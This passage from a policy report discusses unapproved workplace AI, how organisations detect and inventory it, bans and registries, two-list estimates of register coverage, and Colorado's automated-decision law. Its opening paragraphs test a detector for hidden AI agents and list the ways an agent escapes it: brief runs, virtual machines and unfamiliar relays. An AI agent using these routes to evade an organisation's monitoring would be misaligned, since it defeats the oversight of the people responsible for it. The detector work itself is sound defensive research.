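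The researchers' own detector also checks whether the outside service a program contacts is a known AI provider. In a small test on one Windows laptop, with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless programs, it flagged none of the harmless programs and found every agent in most of the five runs. Some providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, and the detector could identify those providers only during the one to five minutes that the laptop stored their names.

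An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. The detector scans every hour, so if the scans were independent, eight of them would have about a 96% chance of catching such an agent at least once (1 − (2/3)^8). An agent would usually escape detection if it ran once for ten seconds, ran inside a virtual machine, or connected through an unfamiliar relay.

### How much unapproved use there is

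Three large surveys from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring shadow AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covers people in 47 countries. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) covers German employees, and *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) covers public sector workers in ten countries.

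| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result | Who paid for it or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, from a survey of 48,000 people | How often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% at least once, 31% "sometimes" or more often | KPMG and the university paid; the university ran it |
| Arntz and colleagues | About 9,800 German employees, 2024, weighted to be representative | Whether the employer had formally introduced their main AI tool | About a third of AI users said yes | Germany's labour ministry paid |
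| Esnaashari and colleagues | 3,362 workers from a paid online panel, March 2025 | Whether they used generative AI, and whether their organisation had adopted AI | EU 65% and 19%, UK 55% and 36%, US 70% and 32% | Researchers mainly at the Alan Turing Institute ran it |

These questions only approximate how many people use AI tools their employer has not approved, because somebody can also break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it data it isn't meant to have. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of the employees who used AI used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so 58% did not report using an employer's tool. The survey also found that 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

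In Germany, 64% of employees used AI. For about two-thirds of them, or roughly 43% of all employees, the main tool was one their employer had not formally introduced. But an employer can allow a tool without introducing it, and many employers have no position. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a UK survey of about 1,000 family doctors, found that employers had not encouraged 85% of them to use generative AI and had not prohibited 91% from using it. Most of these doctors therefore had neither a rule against using AI nor an approval for it.

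The gap between individual and organisational AI use in the public sector also needs careful interpretation. A German teacher who says the school hasn't adopted AI may have the head teacher's permission to use a chatbot for lesson plans. The online panel probably attracts people who like technology, and Esnaashari and colleagues warn that it does not represent the whole public workforce. Still, the gap appears in all four regions they studied, and in the EU it is too wide for the choice of panel to explain easily.

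German employers seem to notice much less of this than their staff report. Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025) describes a survey of 604 companies by Bitkom, a digital industry association. In the survey, 8% of companies said that private AI tools were in widespread use among their employees, twice the share a year earlier. Another 17% knew of isolated cases, and 17% suspected some. More than half neither knew of any such use nor suspected it. These are percentages of companies, so they can't be compared directly with percentages of workers.

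Commercial surveys tend to give bigger numbers. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a survey by the career site Resume Now, which found that 76% of 1,020 employees used "personally sourced" AI tools for work. That wording includes tools the employer would have allowed. The Melbourne figure may be too low, because people under-report their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys. Together, these surveys suggest that a large minority of employees, and perhaps a majority in office jobs, use some AI that their organisation did not provide. How much of this use breaks a rule is much less certain.

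### How far the spreadsheet comparison holds

Staff turn to undisclosed AI for much the same reason they turn to end-user computing, which is that the official systems do not meet a need. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some whose employers banned generative AI used it secretly, partly because the official software was slow for them to work with. One described the difficulty of pressing a series of buttons to find a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use when it seemed to improve the work.

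A spreadsheet normally stays on the organisation's own machines, whereas a public chatbot sends whatever a clerk pastes into it to another company. Unlisted AI can therefore do harm even when every answer it gives is right. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees who used AI had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public tool. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code.

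Checking a chatbot's answers is also harder. A chatbot may not give the same answer twice, so an auditor who wants to know what it told a clerk about an applicant needs a record of the original exchange. If the clerk used a personal account, that record belongs to the clerk, and scanning the shared drives, which turned up old workbooks, would not find it.

The agent differs most from a spreadsheet because it can act, and one of the things it can do is make more tools. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model. In each month, an organisation's stock of unapproved tools changes as follows:

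tools next month = (1 − r + b) × tools now + tools that staff create with agents

Here r is the share of tools that the organisation retires or staff abandon each month, and b is the average number of new tools that each existing tool creates per month without a person's involvement. Spreadsheets don't create other spreadsheets, so their b is zero and the stock eventually levels off. If b is larger than r, the stock grows exponentially. With b at 0.10 and r at 0.05, it would double in about 14 months even if staff created nothing more. Raising r to 0.15 would stop the exponential growth. If each employee created half a tool a month, the stock would then settle at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten tools per employee.

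These values are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of b. Most scripts that an agent leaves behind probably create nothing. A real organisation would run out of useful tasks or computing budget long before exponential growth got very far. But staff can now make tools faster than anyone can list them, whatever the value of b.

### Bans

The best evidence on employers' policies comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2024, through the national statistics office. Among comparable workers, 83% had used AI chatbots for work if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% if their employer did not. Where the employer banned chatbots, use was about a third of the baseline rate. About 6% of workers were under a ban.

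The Melbourne survey appears to contradict this, but its figures cover only employees who use AI, and a ban turns ordinary use into a violation. Where their organisation bans generative AI, 67% of these employees reported conduct the survey classed as breaking policy, compared with 56% where a policy guides its use and 33% where there is no policy. Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may be ineffective.

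Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, 470 of whom use chatbots. It bans chatbots, and use falls by two-thirds, leaving about 157 people who use them against the rules. A survey of only AI users would find that all of them break the ban, even though most of the original users stopped.

The Danish figures also have weaknesses, and the true reduction is probably smaller than two-thirds. Humlum and Vestergaard compared different workers at one time rather than following the same workers before and after a ban. Employers may ban chatbots where staff had little use for them anyway, although the comparison was between people in the same occupation. Workers under a ban also have a reason to deny using chatbots, even to a statistics office, but a great many would have to lie to account for the whole reduction.

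Bans by governments and suppliers have worked less well. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the use of tools for getting around the block rose, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper also estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. A later version (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that estimate with a mixed result, in which less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work and experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

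OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in countries including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) searched scientific preprints for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", and estimated that by August 2023 ChatGPT use was 7.7% higher in the blocked countries than elsewhere. Scientists who write in a second language have more need of a writing tool, but the difference remained when the comparison was limited to Asian countries where English is not an official language. An employer's ban is different because the employer can inspect its own laptops and dismiss people.

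### Approved tools, amnesties and registries

The usual alternative to a ban is to give staff an approved assistant. In Denmark, 38% of employers in the surveyed occupations had their own chatbot. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that launched one in November 2023 to give staff an assistant that could handle patient data securely.

Employers who encourage chatbots get more use of them. In the Danish survey, daily use was 21% with encouragement and 8% without. Encouragement may not reduce unapproved use, however, because the survey's overall rates don't show whether clerks switch from a personal account to the office's assistant or use both. An approved tool is easier to justify by its effect on data and records. Even a clerk who moves only half of their work to it sends less data to outsiders and leaves a record of that half.

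There is less evidence for amnesties and agent registries, and there do not appear to be any published measurements of how many tools either brings to light. The reasoning for an amnesty is sound enough. Staff who declare a banned tool are admitting to a breach, so they have a reason to stay silent apart from the paperwork. An employer can remove that reason by promising not to punish anyone who declares a tool within a month. Staff also have to believe that they can keep the tool or get a substitute, or they will expect to lose something useful by declaring it.

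An agent registry lists each agent's owner, purpose and permissions. It should work best if the organisation issues credentials only to registered agents. The welfare office's inbox agent could still run unregistered under an employee's login. Preventing this means limiting what employees' logins can do, which hinders employees as well as agents.

Canale and Soulis suggest a milder response. When their detector finds an agent, the user has to acknowledge a notice of the policy, but the agent keeps running. They argue that blocking drives people to less visible channels. A notice at least helps employees who did not know the rule, and judging by the Melbourne survey, there are many of them. Canale and Soulis tested whether the detector finds agents, but not whether people change their behaviour after reading the notice.

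### Listing an assistant that does everything

Suppose the welfare office bans nothing, buys an assistant for all its staff and enters it in the inventory. The entry must state a purpose, but no single purpose would describe the assistant well. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and academics it paid, sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that had bought ChatGPT for their staff. More than half of active users wrote documents with it and nearly half did technical work, but large shares also used it for research, planning, legal questions and finance. Many messages fitted none of the main categories. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found from a representative US survey that at least one worker in five used generative AI for 40% of all job tasks.

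*Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analysed 30,503 conversations with a hospital's approved chat tool. Most were about emails and documents, but some called for clinical judgement, probably because a few clinicians were using the tool although the hospital had given them others. Listing the tool in an AI inventory as "general office assistance" would be accurate but give an auditor almost no information. An entry based on the tool's intended users would have missed the clinical conversations, which are the ones a regulator would care about.

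Listing every use is also impractical. The OpenAI sample averages about 8,900 messages per organisation. Reading them at a minute each would take nearly 150 hours, and most would be about things like the wording of an email.

US federal agencies can keep their AI inventories short by reporting common uses collectively, but someone has to notice when a common use becomes a high-impact one that needs its own entry. A clerk who asks an AI assistant to summarise an applicant's file may later ask it whether the applicant seems honest. The second request requires no purchase, installation or new login, so nothing prompts anyone to update the inventory.

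One workable boundary is repetition. If the clerk saves the question as a template and the whole team starts using it on every file, the office has in effect built a scoring tool, which can have a name, an owner and an inventory entry like any other. A single improper question is better treated as a conduct issue, under a rule about what clerks may not ask. The template would also be easier to find than the question, provided staff save it in the approved assistant and not in their own files.

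For the rest, the office could use the assistant's own records. OpenAI's researchers used software to sort messages into categories without reading individual ones, which suggests that an employer could do the same to get a rough picture of how its staff use the assistant. Flagging questions about named applicants would be even more useful, but somebody would then have to read the flagged questions. The hospital's staff also put trivia questions and creative writing into their tool, and employees who think a manager is reading their conversations may well go back to their personal accounts.

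## Measuring and closing the gap

An outsider can estimate how many systems an inventory misses by independently compiling a second list and checking how much the two overlap. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

### The two-list estimate

Suppose a city's register lists 60 automated decision systems. A researcher who has not seen the register reads contracts and council minutes, talks to staff, and finds 40 systems that meet the same scope test. Fifteen of the 40, or 37.5%, turn out to be on the register. If the 40 are a fair sample of the city's systems, the register should contain about 37.5% of them all, which makes the total about 60 ÷ 0.375 = 160. The general formula is:

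N = (a × b) / m

Here a is the number of systems on the register (60), b is the number the search found (40), and m is the number on both lists (15). Together the two lists contain 85 different systems, so the estimate implies that another 75 are on neither.

The result depends heavily on the overlap, which is often small. Statisticians therefore use Chapman's correction, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end: (61 × 41) / 16 − 1 = 155. The usual 95% interval runs from about 105 to 205, which puts coverage between 29% and 57%. That range is too wide to detect a small improvement in the register since last year, but it would contradict a claim that the register was nearly complete.

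### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that the search is no more likely to find a registered system than an unregistered one. In practice, the official and the researcher can both easily find a face recognition system with a large contract and bad press, but both have trouble finding a small scoring workbook. This makes the overlap between the register and the search results too large, so the estimate is too low.

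The city's figures could, for instance, come from 24 prominent systems and 336 obscure ones:

| | On the register | Found by the search | On both | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 18 | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| Obscure | 42 | 24 | 3 | 336 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 15 | 360 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group separately, but gives 160 when applied to the totals. True coverage would be 17%. A researcher can reduce this error by estimating each group separately, but an overlap of three is a weak basis for an estimate, because one more match would cut the figure for obscure systems from 336 to 252.

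Other mistakes make the estimate too high. A journalist who looks for systems that a register omits will find few that are on it. The researcher may also fail to notice that two names refer to the same system. If that happened with five of the fifteen matches, the estimate would rise from 160 to 240. The estimate leaves out any system that could not have appeared on either list, such as a workbook that no contract mentions and no official knows about.

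An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by randomly choosing which offices to search, because only one of the two lists has to be a fair sample. Suppose the auditor picks ten of the city's 100 offices at random and searches each one thoroughly. The share of systems found there that also appear on the register is a fair estimate of the register's coverage, even if the register over-represents prominent systems. A thorough search would mean interviewing staff, scanning shared drives and tracing some decisions back to the software behind them, which might take a week per office.

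### Uses on AI so far

There appear to be no published two-list estimates for an AI inventory. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites uses of the method in software inspection and in security audits by language models, and applies it to a related problem. Its experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and temporarily shut down the components that passed records to two sets of logs. A separate record showed the system's final state.

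When Theodoro compared the logs with that end state, the interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With the logs alone, which had lost records in the same outages, it contained the true number in only ten. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because they were faulty.

A register and a search of newspaper stories have the same weakness as those logs, because both tend to miss obscure systems. A scan of an agency's servers would make a better second list. The width of the interval may not reveal the problem. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth higher among actions that the end-state record could not show. The interval then contained the true value in only 19% of trials, but it was barely wider than before.

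For governments, some of the material for a comparison already exists. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that several sources for the same jurisdiction "overlapped only selectively". Under the formula, a small overlap would normally imply that many systems are missing, but here it would partly reflect differences in what the sources set out to list. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) describes a study that compared the federal inventory with two other kinds of official record, including the notices agencies publish about their databases of personal information. Those notices could serve as a second list if somebody worked out which ones involve AI that belongs in the inventory.

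The method would have failed on California's first inventory, which listed no systems. With no overlap between the register and the outside search, the formula divides by zero, and Chapman's version gives only the number of systems the search found.

### How much evidence each remedy has

Nobody seems to have measured an inventory's coverage before and after a change in the rules, so the evidence for every remedy is indirect.

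| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outside checks | Good evidence that they find missing or faulty entries |
| Duties that apply whatever the technology | Good evidence that they reach simple tools, usually after the harm |
| A presumption that the owner must rebut in writing | Some evidence that it leaves a record of exclusions |
| Published exclusions with reasons | Some evidence that outsiders can spot doubtful ones |
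| A broad definition with light duties | Mixed |
| Declarations by vendors | Plausible, but unmeasured |
| Penalties for failing to register | Plausible, but little use where nobody checks |

### Outside checks

Outside checks work because the people searching have no stake in what they find. New York's Comptroller found potential violations that the city had missed, journalists named tools that California's first list omitted, and the project team at Chambers and Hamill's bank found critical tools that no manager had declared.

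The Comptroller's auditors, however, looked only at employers that had already published something. A check meant to raise coverage has to start from something other than published disclosures, such as a randomly chosen office or a sample of refused applications. California could interview ten of the 165 agencies that reported no high-risk systems. This would cost little, and if even two of the ten had a system to declare, the state would know that its list was far from complete.

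### A broad definition with light duties

A regime can define AI systems broadly if most of the systems it covers then require very little work. In the hypothetical agency with 200 tools, the broad test covers 150, including all 20 harmful ones, and the machine-learning test covers 16, including six of the harmful ones. Suppose a short register entry takes half an hour and a full assessment takes five days.

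| Approach | Work | Harmful tools assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning test, all 16 assessed | 80 days | 6 |
| Broad test, all 150 assessed | 750 days | 20 |
| Broad test, 150 short entries, the riskiest 30 assessed | 160 days | 18, if the sorting misses two |

The last approach takes twice as much work as the machine-learning test but assesses three times as many harmful tools. Its weak point is the sorting, because if owners play down their own tools, the 18 could easily fall to six. But the other tools would still have entries, so an auditor could recheck how they were sorted.

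New York City's task force of 2018–19 shows how a broad definition can fail when nobody knows what it will be used for. The law that created the task force covered algorithms that made decisions or helped make them, and asked for recommendations on how the city should oversee them. Members asked for a list of the systems the city used, but the city did not provide one, and some members complained publicly that they could not give useful advice without examples. Members were left to debate the wording in the abstract. An agency that worried about its spreadsheet formulas could not tell whether being covered would mean a one-line entry or a year of audits.

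A list of even 50 real tools would have let the task force test each wording of the definition and count how many tools it covered. In 2022 the city council required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which produces roughly the list the task force lacked.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry said the law would drive companies away from the state. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement less than three weeks later.

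The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, starts from any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, and no longer depends on whether the software is AI. Its duties are also lighter. The law firm Davis Polk lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the requirements lawmakers dropped. A company mainly has to post a notice that it uses such a tool, explain any adverse decision within 30 days, let people correct their data, and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

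The definition is narrower than its opening suggests. The act excludes 14 kinds of technology, including calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also excludes several kinds of activity, including fraud prevention. The spreadsheet exclusion might not cover the welfare office's workbook, because seven points stop a payment before anyone analyses anything, but the fraud prevention exclusion still could.

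When Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed the law in *A view from DC* on 20 November 2026, it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general has to adopt the accompanying rules by that date. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

The argument over the act's breadth continued even after its duties were lightened. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wants the rules to tighten the act's threshold, which it considers far lower than the one in California's privacy regulations.

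### Objections to breadth

A broad definition can swamp reviewers with trivial entries. NASA's 2025 inventory, for example, listed 425 uses, only one of which was high-impact. Reviewers can sort entries by what depends on them, and agencies can report common uses as a group. Sorting is only as reliable as the flags that owners put on their entries, so someone also has to check a sample of the unflagged ones.

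Small firms have a stronger complaint. Colorado's law has no exemption for small firms and also covers nonprofits, while California's rules leave out most businesses with revenue below about $28 million, unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. Working out what a law requires costs a two-person letting agency about as much as it costs a national chain. The US Chamber of Commerce also objects that Colorado published no cost figures for its draft rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), so neither side can say how much compliance would cost.

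A small letting agency can wrongly refuse a tenant just as a chain can, and its size doesn't lessen the harm to the tenant. Posting a notice and sending a letter after a refusal take little work. Other parts of the draft are more demanding, such as naming every source of personal data. Exempting small firms from that kind of paperwork, but not from the basic notice, seems a reasonable compromise.

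Critics also warn that a register can become an end in itself. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews this literature. Some researchers have called registers "ethics theater" and found that the early ones in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial tools and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

A Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, described by Peljto and colleagues, found that filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But watchdogs in the study found the published entries of limited use, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. An agency could measure coverage only among tools that affect people, so that padding its list with other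 tools, such as stationery formulas, would not improve the figure.

### Presuming that a tool is covered

Under most scope tests, a regulator has to show that a tool is covered. Under a rebuttable presumption, the tool is in scope if certain facts hold, unless its owner produces evidence that it isn't. This shift matters because the owner has nearly all the evidence.

Colorado's law covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would presume this when a score, ranking or similar output meets three conditions:

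- It concerns the person the decision is about.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, or it screened what the decision-maker saw.
- It is consistent with the decision.

An inspector could establish these facts from records, without judging how much weight anyone gave the output. That makes this presumption harder to avoid than the federal one, which depends on the "principal basis" test.

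The department offered two versions, which differ in what counts as trivial and what evidence rebuts the presumption. Under Standard 1, a factor is not trivial just because other factors mattered more. An owner could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. The owner could rebut the presumption by showing that a qualified person with the authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome.

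Standard 1 would almost certainly cover the résumé software that supplies 30% of an applicant's score, but under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the interview and test together played a much larger role. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected the choice of standard to determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered.

According to Crenshaw, the department's interim draft of October 2026 adopted Standard 2. The draft raised the legislature's low threshold, "non-de minimis", to something close to "substantial". New York's rule-makers narrowed their hiring law in much the same way.

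Crenshaw still objects that the presumption treats agreement as proof of influence. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool will trigger it, so the presumption applies more often as tools improve. This is a fair point about the evidence, but the presumption only decides who has to investigate whether the tool influenced the reviewer. An owner could easily test this by having reviewers record their own view on a sample of cases before seeing the tool's output, which an applicant could not do.

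By contrast, EPIC, a privacy group, says many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility. Standard 2 gives that view some support, because a company could probably document a reviewer's authority and expertise without showing that the reviewer ever disagreed with the tool.

The evidence for presumptions comes mainly from the 110 exclusions that federal agencies recorded in writing. An auditor can check these records, but they don't show that the presumption brought more systems into scope.

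### Publishing exclusions

Written reasons are more useful if outsiders can read them. California's paragraphs on withdrawn systems are short, but they show that two of the withdrawals should be re-examined. Publication also lets people compare how different owners classify the same product. If nine agencies list a fraud detector and a tenth says it is out of scope, the tenth should explain why.

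An owner can't publish a reason for excluding a tool it never considered, so this remedy does little about overlooked tools. Requiring reasons for an empty list would help a little. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and readers can't tell which of them had looked for tools to register. A statement of who searched, where and when would show which municipalities had looked and found nothing.

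If each reason takes half an hour to write, the hypothetical agency could explain in 25 hours why all 50 tools fall outside its broad test. Reasons that would reveal security measures or trade secrets are harder to publish, but a tool's owner could give them to a regulator.

### Declarations by vendors

A buyer can require its suppliers to declare any AI in their products, including AI added in a later update. This should save work, because a vendor with 400 customers can answer once instead of each customer investigating separately. The requirement also suits the many tools that arrive inside software an organisation already owns.

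Colorado's act makes part of this a legal duty. A developer must describe a covered tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and must tell customers about significant updates. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company that builds another firm's covered tool into its own product to obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on. The act also voids contract clauses that protect a party from liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026), so buyers have another reason to ask what they are buying.

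Much still depends on how the vendor describes the tool. The disclosure duties apply only if the vendor marketed, configured or sold it to influence such decisions. A general chatbot falls outside the act if nobody intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Vendor declarations also can't reveal a workbook that an analyst built or a free account that a clerk opened. No figures appear to have been published on how many unlisted systems these declarations have revealed.

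### Penalties for failing to register

A larger penalty does little without a real chance of detection. New York had daily fines but hardly looked for violations, so its experience is a poor guide to what fines could do with proper inspections.

How the offence is defined may matter more than the size of the fine. If an owner breaks the rule only by leaving out a covered system, the regulator must first prove that the system is covered. The regulator can avoid that dispute if the offence is having no written scope assessment on file, because it only has to ask for the assessment. An owner who doubts that a tool is covered would then have no reason to think a fine less likely.

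Heavy fines for honest mistakes could discourage owners from correcting their lists. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wants that promise written into the rules, along with a chance to fix mistakes, because a policy statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

### Duties that apply whatever the technology

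A law can also attach duties to the decision, regardless of the tool used to make it. Discrimination law generally applies to how an employer or lender treats people, whether the decision came from a neural network, a points table or a manager's hunch. The tool's owner therefore can't avoid these duties by calling it a spreadsheet.

Some states have recently confirmed this for AI. Cunningham and Witt explain that under Connecticut's new law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, though a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. That gives employers a reason to test even though the law doesn't require audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and has banned the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The Illinois rule depends on a definition of AI, but the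 state's older discrimination law covers employers that use simpler tools.

Good evidence shows that general law can reach simple software. Australia's courts dealt with Robodebt without asking whether it was artificial intelligence, though only after the scheme had run for years. General law usually depends on somebody who has suffered harm, suspects the reason and can afford to complain. Notices and inventories make complaining easier, because an applicant who knows a score was involved can ask to see it.

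These laws also have their own scope tests, based on people and harms instead of software. Discrimination law protects groups defined by traits such as race, sex and disability, and shift workers are not usually among them. Unless the workbook's false flags also fell unequally on a protected group, the applicants whose rent support stopped would have to rely on another rule, such as a duty to give reasons or a right of appeal.
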